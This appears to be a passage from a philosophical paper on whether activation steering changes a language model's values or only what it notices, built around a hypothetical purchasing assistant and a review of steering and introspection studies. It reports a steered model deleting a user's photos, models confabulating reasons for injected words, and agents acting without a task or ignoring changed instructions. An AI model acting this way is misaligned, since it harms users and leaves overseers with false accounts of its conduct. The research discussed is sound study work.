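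Mr. B. had never cared much about music. He liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, and his taste had hardly changed in decades. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. He especially liked the recordings from the 1970s and 1980s, when Cash's voice was fuller. But whenever the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites.

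On most theories of desire, Mr. B. wanted to listen to Johnny Cash while the stimulation was on. He sought out the music, enjoyed it and spent money on it, and he had opinions about which recordings were best. It would be strange to say that he never really liked it because a flat battery could end the liking. So a preference doesn't have to survive the end of the stimulation in order to be genuine. (His old taste may have remained as a standing preference throughout.)

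His illness shows that lasting a long time isn't enough to make something a value either. Mr. B. hoarded things and sought reassurance for most of his life, and he agreed to brain surgery to be rid of these compulsions. They had lasted far longer than his love of Johnny Cash, but he didn't value them. Mantione and colleagues considered whether listening to the music was a new compulsion and decided it wasn't, because he enjoyed it, felt no anxiety beforehand and was not distressed when he couldn't listen.

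One case can't show how the stimulation worked. It may have acted directly on the reward system or changed how Mr. B. saw himself. He felt more confident after the treatment, called himself "Mr. B. II", and imagined himself as the hero of a film when he listened to the songs. The second explanation is close to a change of persona. A taste in music is also less significant than a value like honesty. But neither point makes duration a better test, since the preference would have depended on the battery either way.

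Duration matters for other reasons. Scanlon's example of the neuroscientist suggests that a brief, artificial state reveals little about someone's character, and an office that relies on its assistant's concern for emissions needs to know whether anyone can switch it off. But suppose the office leaves the environment vector on all year, and the assistant gives emissions the same extra weight whether it is buying paper or booking couriers, even when nobody mentions the climate. The assistant would go back to Supplier A if someone removed the vector, just as Mr. B. would have gone back to the Rolling Stones, but that doesn't count against the claim that steering changed what it values.

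## Resistance to counter-prompts and the system's own account

People who value something don't usually give it up the first time someone objects. An office could therefore test its steered assistant with a counter-prompt, text in the input that pushes against the steered behaviour. The office could tell the assistant to buy the cheapest paper, argue that $20 is too much to pay for avoiding 6 kg of carbon dioxide, or remind the assistant that its job is to keep costs down. If the assistant still buys from Supplier B, that is some evidence that it values lower emissions.

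Steered models often resist prompts that ask for the opposite behaviour. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) made vectors for programming languages and for libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. They steered three small models towards one option while the prompt explicitly asked for its rival. The models often used the steered option anyway, especially when it was a common choice such as Python or the NumPy library, and less reliably when it was a rare one. But this resistance alone doesn't show that steering changed what the models value, because a model can write NumPy code against instructions without valuing NumPy.

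*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) covers two models whose standing instructions told them to be dishonest or dismissive. Steering substantially restored the better behaviour. This is useful for safety, and it looks more impressive than the NumPy result because the vector is for a virtue, but both experiments tested a vector against text.

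### Steering and evidence on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation of how such contests turn out. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses about how to answer, either in line with some concept c, such as a psychopathic character, or not (c′). By Bayes' rule, the odds of c after reading a text x are

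p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the model's inclination before it reads the text. The second is the evidence in the text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. On this account, steering changes the first term and the prompt changes the second.

Steering adds a constant if the model's log odds depend on its activation h in a linear way, as w·h plus a fixed number. Adding m·d to h then raises the log odds by m × (w·d), whatever the text says. Text works through examples. Each example that fits c counts against c′, so the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. In practice language models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues use N^(1−α) instead. The full formula is

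log odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, a is how strongly the model responds to steering, b is its starting inclination, γ is the weight of the examples, and α is how quickly their effect diminishes. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%.

To test the formula, the researchers used five sets of 1,000 statements that express psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. A small Llama model was asked whether it would say each statement. The researchers put up to 128 examples before the question, with the answers that a character with that trait or belief would give, and steered the model towards or away from that character. For each set, they averaged the model's answers at each of 725 combinations of steering strength and number of examples, then fitted the formula's four constants.

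The formula predicted the averages at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. It did about as well for Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and for a much larger Llama. The averages are partly easy to predict because many of the probabilities are close to 1. Predicting how many examples it takes to raise the probability above 50% at a given strength is harder, but the correlation was still 0.97 for the small Llama and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula also worked on a task unrelated to characters, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news (correlation 0.96).

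The purchasing assistant can show how the terms add up. Let c be choosing the greener supplier, and let the text be a list of past orders in which the office chose the cheaper one. These examples count against c, so their term is negative. With a = 2, b = −2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5,

log odds of B = 2m − 2 − √N

| Steering strength | No past orders | 4 past orders | 16 past orders | 64 past orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
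| 0 | 12% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | under 1% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 50% |

At a strength of 2, four past orders are enough to bring the assistant back to an even chance. At a strength of 3 it takes sixteen, and at 5 it takes sixty-four.

A given counter-prompt contributes a fixed amount to the sum, so an engineer can outweigh it by increasing the steering strength. An assistant that gives in at a strength of 2 but holds firm at 3 hasn't acquired new principles because of the increase. Resistance alone therefore can't show that steering changed a value, because it mostly reflects the steering strength. But Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula breaks down under very strong steering, when the answers drift towards 50% even after many examples. Some counter-prompts may therefore be too strong to outweigh with any vector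 that leaves the model working properly.

### Whether values would look any different

Human values arguably work like this too. Enough pressure sways most people, and those who care more take more pressure to sway. The same additive form also follows from the logit formula for an assistant that weighs money against emissions. If w is what a kilogram is worth to the assistant and s is the noise in its choices, the log odds of B are (6w − 20)/s. With s at 4, raising w from $2 to $4 raises the log odds from −2 to 1. A good fit to an additive formula is therefore not evidence that steering leaves values unchanged.

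The reply is right about that, but the two formulas give different results for other orders. A higher value per kilogram adds 3 to the log odds when B saves 6 kg, 6 when it saves 12 kg and nothing when the suppliers pollute equally. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering adds the same a·m every time. Their statements had no stakes to vary, so their data can't show which formula is right. An engineer could test this by varying the savings, although higher salience would also make the shift grow with the savings.

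Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as raising the model's "belief" in a concept, but it is also unclear what this belief is about. It is closer to a guess about which character is speaking than to a belief about the world, such as how much Supplier A pollutes. If language models have values only through the characters they play, changing a model's values might just mean making it more confident that the speaker is, for example, an environmentalist. But the formula gives only the odds that the character is present. It doesn't measure what the character would give up for cleaner air.

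Their text also contained only examples, not arguments. An instruction or an objection might not add to the log odds in the same way. This matters because a system's values ought to be evident in how differently it responds to reasons and to repetition.

### Hard to outweigh or defended

A woman who gives money every month to a charity that treats malaria may ignore friends who tell her for years to stop. She would stop at once, and look for another charity, if she learned that the director had been stealing the donations. Someone who gave only out of habit might eventually stop because of the friends' pressure, but not because of the theft.

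So which counter-prompts a steered system resists matters more than how much it resists. The office could repeat "buy from A" twenty times in one trial and, in another, include one credible sentence saying that Supplier B invented its emissions figures. If the vector only pushes towards B, the twenty repetitions should have more effect than the single sentence. If the assistant is defending lower emissions, it should drop B after the single sentence, because that sentence removes its reason for choosing B and the repetitions give it no new reason to choose A.

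A reminder is useful in another way. If the office reminds the assistant to keep costs down, it adds no new fact about the paper but makes the price more prominent. When this is enough to send the assistant back to A, the vector had probably crowded out the price rather than changed what a kilogram is worth. (Models may also take a reminder as an instruction, so it should say only that cost matters, without telling the assistant what to buy.)

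An agent that defends a goal will also accept some drawbacks to achieve it. Suppose the office objects that B delivers three days later. An assistant that cares about emissions might reply that the paper isn't urgent and accept the delay, but not if the office has run out. The reply alone would be weak evidence that the assistant cares about emissions, since Lu, Song and Wang's steered model produced arguments even for a false claim about the alphabet, so the assistant's choices must also change with how serious the drawback is.

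*The Pain Axis* (2026), which describes models steered with a vector for pain, shows that a model can persist in a choice that serves no evident goal. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photos and a harmless action involving a desk lamp, a steered model deleted the photos 83% of the time, compared with 0% without steering. These choices didn't depend on any promise of relief, whereas a person in severe pain might do something terrible to make it stop. The model also kept choosing a harmful button however the researchers worded the question. One steered model still answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly, so general confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

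Giving way to a counter-prompt doesn't prove that a value is absent, either. An employee who cares about the climate may still buy from A when her manager tells her to, because she also thinks the decision is the manager's to make. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, so a steered assistant could likewise care about emissions and still comply. The engineer can check how the assistant makes the choices that the instruction leaves open. If the office forbids paying more than $5 extra, an assistant that still cares about emissions should pick the paper with the lowest emissions within that limit.

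### When the model resists the steering

A model can also overcome the steering vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain various things while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards human body positions throughout its answer to a question about how to calculate a probability. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

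The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted only responses in which the model openly started again and gave a better answer. This happened in 3.8% of the large Llama's steered responses and under 1% of those from each of the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

One possible interpretation is that the model wanted to answer the question all along and the vector only distracted it. If so, steering changed what was salient to the model but not its aim, and the case resembles Archer's parent with intrusive thoughts.

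However, the model may not have detected anything inside itself when it restarted, because reading the off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as if it had just written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering.

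This result is consistent with the model's original aim surviving the steering. People often notice they have wandered off the subject when they hear themselves talk, and this is a mistake only because they meant to talk about something else. The model likewise treated an essay on body positions as a mistake, which suggests that it still had some standard for a good answer.

The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. Once a model has written a few sentences on the right subject, those sentences could keep it on that subject. To measure this, the researchers let the steered model continue from different openings and had another model score how relevant each continuation was.

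| Opening | Relevance of what followed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal means the model has of staying on topic. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not. These features may contribute to the correction, but the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring system.

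Two further results are reasons not to read too much into the words "wait, I made a mistake". When the prompt told the large Llama to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, successful restarts rose to 14.8%. The instruction may have made the task more salient, or just made phrases of this kind more likely. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Llama on examples of self-correction, it started again more often, but each attempt was no more likely to succeed.

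The experiments suggest that steering towards an irrelevant topic can leave a model's standard for answering a question in place. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether values such as honesty survive steering aimed at them. An environment vector might change the standard itself, leaving the assistant with nothing to correct. To test this, the engineer could have the steered assistant reread its order from B and look for errors. If it decides that A was the right choice, its old priorities have survived. Finding no error would show little, since even the large Llama started again in only 7.4% of responses.

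Being able to detect steering doesn't seem to help a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector and what it represented. The best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't trained on. But the training also made all five models tested on factual questions easier to steer towards a wrong answer. In a Gemma model, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because the original models often wrote gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A model could therefore report that someone was steering it towards Supplier B and still buy from B.

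### Asking the model

The most direct test is to ask the assistant whether it wants lower emissions. Its answer is evidence only if it depends on the state it describes, and the vector could produce the words without any such state, as when the model behind Golden Gate Claude described itself as the bridge.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for better-grounded self-reports. He told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, added a vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether they noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, since it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own output, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it never reported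 an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

Other researchers doubt that this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they prompted open models to be obsessed with a topic but left their activations unchanged. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the cases apart, so they may only detect that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that open models can detect an anomaly but can't reliably identify it, and tend to make up common, concrete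 concepts instead. For small models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the apparent detection entirely to a bias towards "yes". Such a bias can't explain the results for every model, because Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't show what a steered assistant wants. It could correctly detect that the thought of pollution was unusually active, but that would also be true if the vector had changed only salience.

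Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on wanting, because it concerns what a model says it intended. He wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said that the word was an accident. When he repeated the trial with a "bread" vector added while the model read the preceding sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Vectors for other words didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector after the word had appeared.

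The model therefore seems to check the word against some record of what it was going to say. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of such a record in the KV cache of Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the model had answered freely, they replaced the cached results for the question with those for a question about haggis. The model's answer no longer matched the record, and it reported that someone else had written the beginning. When the researchers had written an opening about haggis themselves, the altered cache made the model accept it as its own.

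A steered assistant's claim that it meant to choose Supplier B is no evidence that it values lower emissions. The claim could be right in the limited sense that the choice matches the record the vector left behind, but a vector that only made emissions salient could leave the same record. Similarly, a man who finds "buy milk" in his diary will say he meant to buy milk, even if someone forged the entry. The assistant's explanation for its choice deserves even less trust, given how readily Opus invented one for "bread".

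A steered model's account of itself may also depend on when the steering is applied. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes tests on a small Llama model that rated its own states, such as how focused it was. Steering it before the question barely changed most of the ratings, while steering from the question onwards produced between 68% and 104% of the full effect. So the vector mostly changed how the model answered, not an earlier state that the answer reported. An engineer could avoid this by switching the environment vector off before asking, but then the answer would come from an unsteered assistant.

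A model's denials are no more reliable than its claims. When injected with a vector for "ocean", Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The denials that Berg and Kaiser recorded from OLMo as it removed negative steering are just as hard to trust.

Treating the assistant's account as a prediction and checking it is safer. The engineer could ask the steered assistant how much extra it would pay to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide, then measure what it does pay. An accurate answer would show some knowledge of its own dispositions, though an assistant for which emissions were merely salient might predict its choices equally well. Asking what would make it stop buying from B would be more informative. If it answers that it would stop on learning that the emissions figures were false, and it does stop when it learns this, its account describes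 a concern with emissions that guides its choice.

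## Flexible pursuit of a goal

If an assistant drops Supplier B after learning that B's emissions figures are false, it is treating B as a means to something else. Similarly, someone who wants to get to the office will take the bus when the trains are on strike and stay at home on a public holiday, whereas someone who walks to the station out of habit may set off even on the holiday. Smith's theory of desire describes this flexible pursuit of a goal. A researcher can test for it by removing the usual means, or the reason for using them, and observing what the agent does next. Psychologists have done this with rats since at least 1981. The methods suit language models fairly well, since they don't require the subject to report its goals, which a rat can't do and a language model may not do accurately.

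### Making the outcome worthless

A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the press. Counting presses doesn't distinguish these two causes.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine distinguished goal-directed actions from habits by changing how much rats valued the food they worked for. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes the method, called outcome devaluation. Rats learned two actions that earned two different foods. The researchers then let them eat their fill of one food, which left their appetite for the other intact. Given the choice again, the rats clearly preferred the action that had earned the other food.

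The researchers gave the rats no food during this final choice. Otherwise, a rat could have performed an action, received a food it was tired of, and learned during the test to stop. Without food, the rat had to combine what it knew about which action earned which food with how much it now wanted each food.

In experiments with people, an instruction can lower an item's value, so no meal is needed. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which people tilt a vending machine left or right to get two different items. They must answer six questions in a row correctly about which tilt produces which item. The experimenter then tells them that one item is now worth fewer credits, and they choose again without seeing what comes out. This version needs only instructions and choices, so a researcher could give it to a language model almost unchanged.

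Animals don't always adjust their behavior when a reward loses its value. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats with moderate training press the lever less once the food is devalued, but rats with extensive training often keep pressing. Such habits are harder to produce in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, report that one group tried to produce them through long training five times and failed each time.

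### Breaking the link between action and outcome

An action can also lose its point because it stops making a difference. One simple measure of the difference it makes is

contingency = P(outcome if the agent acts) − P(outcome if it doesn't)

Suppose that pulling a chain gives a rat a pellet 10% of the time, and that no pellets arrive otherwise. The contingency is 0.1. If the experimenter also delivers free pellets 10% of the time when the rat leaves the chain alone, the contingency falls to 0. Pulling still produces as many pellets as before, and the rat likes them just as much, but the rat no longer has any reason to pull.

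Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar and the other for pellets, and then began giving them one of the foods for free. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, but not on the other. Griffiths and colleagues write that healthy people also perform an action less when it makes less difference to the outcome, and judge it to be less of a cause.

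The two experiments change different terms of one product:

value of an action = contingency × value of the outcome

If a steered assistant values each kilogram of emissions avoided at $4, the 6 kg that Supplier B saves are worth $24 to it. Devaluation would reduce the $4 to zero, and breaking the link between choosing B and lowering emissions would reduce the 6 kg to zero. In either case, an assistant that buys from B to lower emissions should go back to Supplier A. If it stays with B, it prefers B for some other reason.

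*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) applies the contingency test to a simulated learning agent. The agent has a flexible policy and a default policy that slowly copies the flexible one, and it is penalized for departing from the default. It quickly stopped an action that had become pointless after a short period of reward, but took longer to stop after a long period, as animals do. A purchasing assistant with fifty past orders from B in its records might also be slow to change, regardless of what the vector did. An engineer should therefore start each test with a short order history.

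### Wanting that a cue sets off

Kent Berridge's work on incentive salience complicates the distinction between wanting something and merely finding it prominent. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), he separates ordinary wanting, which rests on expectations about what an action will achieve, from a more primitive kind, which he writes as "wanting" in quotation marks. This "wanting" usually comes in short peaks when an animal meets a cue for a reward. It makes the cue attractive and gives the animal a burst of motivation.

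In one experiment, rats briefly worked harder when they heard a sound that had earlier accompanied a reward. Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, the region that surgeons stimulated in Mr. B., made these bursts of effort larger. It didn't change the rats' response to an irrelevant sound or raise their effort between sounds, which depended on what they expected their actions to earn. So the drug strengthened the cue's effect without making the rats expect more from their work.

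Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe this as a rise in the utility that governs a decision, without any rise in the utility that the animal remembers or predicts. They think it explains why some people with addictions keep taking a drug that they no longer expect to enjoy and wish to avoid. Their model has two versions, which in simplified form are

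"wanting" = κ × learned value

"wanting" = learned value + log κ

Here κ is a positive number that reflects the animal's present state, such as hunger or intoxication, and it is 1 when that state is the same as during learning. The first version can only strengthen or weaken a motivation, while the second can also reverse it. Rats that had learned to associate a lever with a mouthful of disgustingly salty water shrank from the lever. When researchers used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium, the rats jumped on the lever and licked it, before they had tasted the water in their new state. If the lever's learned value is −1.3 and log κ is 2, the second version adds them to get 0.7, so the lever becomes attractive. The first version multiplies −1.3 by the same κ, about 7.4, which makes the lever more repulsive.

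Incentive salience falls short of valuing because it depends on the cue and doesn't change the outcome's expected worth. An environment vector could similarly draw the assistant strongly towards anything with a green label without changing its estimate that a kilogram is worth $2.

*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs that a cue has incentive salience: the animal approaches the cue, works to get the cue itself, and works harder for the reward when the cue appears. To look for the second sign, an engineer could let the steered assistant spend $5 on either a printed green label for the box, which has no effect on pollution, or slower delivery, which avoids 2 kg of emissions. An assistant that values lower emissions should choose the delivery. To look for the third, the engineer could compare how many data sheets the assistant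 opens when the catalogue page has a green logo and when it doesn't.

The same stimulation can also lead to real plans. Berridge mentions a man in Germany who, when doctors first switched on an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, realised that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He went the next day, which required him to keep an aim in mind overnight and act on it. Golden Gate Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge constantly, but its replies contain nothing like this trip.

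### Activated goals and activated ideas

Social psychologists faced much the same problem in research on priming, in which a brief exposure to words or pictures affects later behaviour. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had seen words such as "strive" and "attain" did better on a demanding task. They concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well, but the words might just have brought the idea of achievement to mind.

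*Seven principles of goal activation* (Förster, Liberman and Friedman, 2007) proposes criteria for distinguishing an active goal from an idea that is merely on someone's mind, and three of them apply readily to steering. A person with an active goal persists when something gets in the way, tries a second means if the first is blocked, and becomes less motivated once the goal is reached. Someone hunting for lost keys will look under the sofa if they aren't on the table, and will stop looking once they turn up. Merely having the idea of keys in mind makes the word "lock" come to mind faster, but it doesn't create a goal that finding the keys would complete.

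*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a review that combined 351 studies, offers some support for distinguishing value from salience. It compared primes that name a behaviour, such as the word "go", with primes that don't, such as "church". Making the behaviour less valuable weakened the priming effect only when the prime named a behaviour. This looks like a devaluation result, although it comes from comparing studies with different designs.

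Many priming results have also failed to replicate. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated Bargh's experiment with 98 people and found no effect. Bargh's team had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, which would be surprising if the priming had only brought an idea to mind. Harris and colleagues added this delay in a second experiment with 66 people and again found no effect. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of social priming findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of them, and statistically significant in the original direction in only 17%.

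Other researchers still find an effect for achievement goals in particular. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations across 43 results. But the three experiments it adds to an earlier analysis all measured their outcomes within minutes of the prime, so they provide little evidence about persistence. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises two concerns about experiments outside the laboratory, either of which can inflate an average like this.

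An investigation also found that several of Förster's own papers probably contained unreliable data, according to Retraction Watch's *University requests 4th retraction for psychologist under fire*. Journals retracted three of his papers and attached expressions of concern to four. Förster denied manipulating data, according to Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Förster's findings* (2015).

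The 2007 criteria could still be right even if few primes ever activate a goal, because they describe what pursuing a goal involves. But priming research gives no reason to expect that briefly activating an idea will usually produce a goal. It also gives researchers who steer models a reason to choose their settings and record their predictions in advance, and to repeat each other's experiments.

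### The clean supplier is out of stock

The criteria and the rat experiments suggest three tests, each changing one fact in the purchasing assistant's paper order. Each test would start with a steered assistant that reliably pays the extra $20 for B. The engineer would leave the vector on and give no feedback on the assistant's choices.

In the first test, B has run out of paper. The assistant can still buy from A, and it can search for other ways to fill the order. Supplier D's paper has a plain description, with its low emissions figure in a separate data sheet. The office could also combine A's delivery with one due next week, at some cost in staff time. A product called EcoLeaf has a leaf on the packet and a worse emissions figure than A's. The last two columns add the price to the cost of the emissions, at $2 and at $4 per kilogram:

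| Option | Price | Emissions | Total at $2 per kg | Total at $4 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | $100 | 10 kg | 120 | 140 |
| Supplier D | $115 | 5 kg | 125 | 135 |
| A, with combined delivery | $108 | 7 kg | 122 | 136 |
| EcoLeaf | $115 | 12 kg | 139 | 163 |

An assistant that values a kilogram at $2 should buy from A. If steering has raised that value to $4, the assistant should open the data sheet and buy from D. If D then runs out too, it should combine the deliveries, even though that option resembles "Supplier B" only in its effect on pollution.

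If steering has only made emissions salient, the assistant is more likely to choose EcoLeaf, or to settle for A if no visible option looks green. If the vector only pushes towards the answer "B", the assistant may keep trying to order from B or report that it can't complete the purchase. A vector that keeps pollution salient at every step might also prompt the assistant to open the data sheet, so the search alone isn't decisive. There is stronger evidence of a changed value if the assistant searches, rejects EcoLeaf because of the figures, and pays no more for D than it was earlier willing to pay per kilogram.

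An assistant could fail this test for lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses the need to separate how goal-directed a system is from how capable it is. The engineer could do this by running an unsteered copy with a written instruction to lower emissions. Suppose that, over a set of orders with blocked suppliers, the ordinary assistant avoids an average of 2 kg per order, the instructed copy 10 kg and the steered assistant 6 kg. Steering has then produced

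(6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 50%

of the reduction that the model can achieve when it tries. If the instructed copy manages only 2 kg as well, the test is too hard and shows nothing about the vector.

### The emissions figure proves false

In the second test, the engineer tells the assistant that B's true emissions are higher than the catalogue lists, and varies how much higher. At $4 per kilogram, B is worth the extra $20 only if it emits over 5 kg less than A, so the assistant should stay with B if B's true figure is 4.5 kg and switch to A if it is 6 kg. The engineer can therefore use the exchange rate measured earlier to predict where the assistant should switch. An assistant for which emissions are merely salient may not switch there, and the correction could even make it favour B more, because it mentions emissions again.

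But a correction also makes B look dishonest, which is a separate reason to avoid B. A closer equivalent of the free pellets would not affect B's reputation. Suppose the office has a contract under which a broker reduces the emissions of any paper order to 4 kg, whoever supplies the paper. B's label is still true and its paper is still cleaner to make, but buying it no longer lowers the office's emissions. An assistant that wants lower emissions should now buy the cheaper paper and save the $20. One drawn to clean products, or to the word "clean", has no reason to change its choice.

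If the assistant stays with B, the engineer should check that it understood the contract, because steering can interfere with what a network registers, as it did when the maze network lost track of the cheese. The engineer could ask the assistant for each order's total emissions under the contract. If it gives 4 kg for both and still pays more for B, its preference doesn't depend on the emissions the office can affect.

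### The target is already met

In the third test, the office had a target of avoiding 500 kg of emissions this year, and the assistant reads that the office reached it last week. By the 2007 criteria, an assistant that was pursuing the target should now put less effort into avoiding emissions. If emissions are only salient to the assistant, it should keep buying green products, and may even choose greener ones than before, because the announcement mentions emissions again.

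Yet the assistant might also carry on because it cares about emissions more deeply than the office does. If it values avoiding each kilogram for its own sake, it has as much reason to avoid the 501st as the 500th, even though the target is met at 500 kg. A rat can have enough pellets, but it is much less clear what it would mean for an environmentalist to have had enough clean air.

The test therefore needs a goal with a natural end. The engineer could make a vector for meeting targets, or use the environment vector and compare two announcements. The first says that the office has reached its target. The second adds that a national cap now means that other firms will emit whatever the office saves from here on. An assistant that wants to reach the target should go back to A after either announcement, while one that values lower emissions should do so only after the second. If the assistant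 keeps buying from B after both, salience or a push on the output becomes a more likely explanation.

Even then, a failure to stop is weaker evidence than it seems. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* notes that people who have eaten their fill of M&Ms eat more when they see a cue for them, and that smokers respond to pictures of cigarettes in the same way. The people eating M&Ms presumably wanted them at first, but a cue can keep an action going after the desire behind it has faded. The engineer should therefore remove green logos and slogans from the catalogue before the final choice.

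This table gives the results that each reading predicts most clearly:

| What changes | Steering changed a value | Steering changed salience | Steering pushes towards "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B runs out of paper | Finds D, or combines deliveries | Drawn to EcoLeaf, or settles for A | Keeps trying to order from B |
| A broker cuts every order to 4 kg | Returns to A | Tends to stay with B | Stays with B |
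| The office meets its target | Stays with B, unless further savings achieve nothing | Stays with B, perhaps more firmly | Stays with B |

### An actor who would pass

A language model's training text includes many descriptions of how committed people behave. If the vector makes the assistant play an environmentalist, the assistant may look for substitutes and react to the broker exactly as an environmentalist would, because that behavior fits the character.

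Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a central difficulty for psychological experiments on language models, and propose several controls. One is to ask models from other developers to predict the result from a description of the experiment. If they predict it correctly, the result can't be used to distinguish a real state from a continuation of familiar text. This control doesn't help when a researcher compares steered and unsteered runs on identical text, since the text can't explain a difference between them. But the vector may still encode a character from the texts used to derive it, so Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the altered model with a copy that is only instructed to play that character.

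If the instructed copy and the steered assistant make the same choices throughout, a persona is enough to explain the steered assistant's behaviour. That behaviour would still be directed at an outcome, whether the value belongs to the model or to the character it is playing.

### Agents that carry on without a goal

These protocols assume that the unsteered assistant pursues its ordinary goals flexibly, but agents often don't. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from the middle of simulated online shopping, household and science tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the record of earlier steps and told the models they could ask for clarification. In the shopping tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 94.6% of responses and asked for clarification in 5.4%. It took an action in 81.3% of responses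 in the household tasks and 36.7% in the science tasks.

The models' behavior depended heavily on whether the situation suggested a next step. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when it was, for example, holding an object next to a place to put it, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In some responses, the model noted that the task was missing and acted anyway. This is somewhat reasonable, because a few earlier steps can hint at what a user wants, but a model can't tell from a full basket alone whether it contains the right things.

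In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models a complete new task that made the previously recorded action wrong. For example, a shopper who had wanted the blue version of a product might now want red. Like the rat that keeps pressing after long training, the models repeated the old action more often as Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples of successful behaviour. One model wrote that its task was to put two mobile phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

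A related failure is not knowing when to stop. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that goes on investigating a topic after it has all the information it needs. ("Steering" there means supervision by a second model, with no vector involved.)

If a steered assistant keeps buying from a supplier after its employer's instructions change, that doesn't show that the vector changed only what is salient, because an unsteered assistant might do the same. The engineer should first run each test on a goal the office has put in writing. To count as a value, the steered concern for emissions then needs to be only about as flexible as the assistant's ordinary goals. Better training might raise that standard by making assistants more flexible. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for ignoring changes of task, one small model's average success in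 unfamiliar settings rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

### Steering in agent tasks

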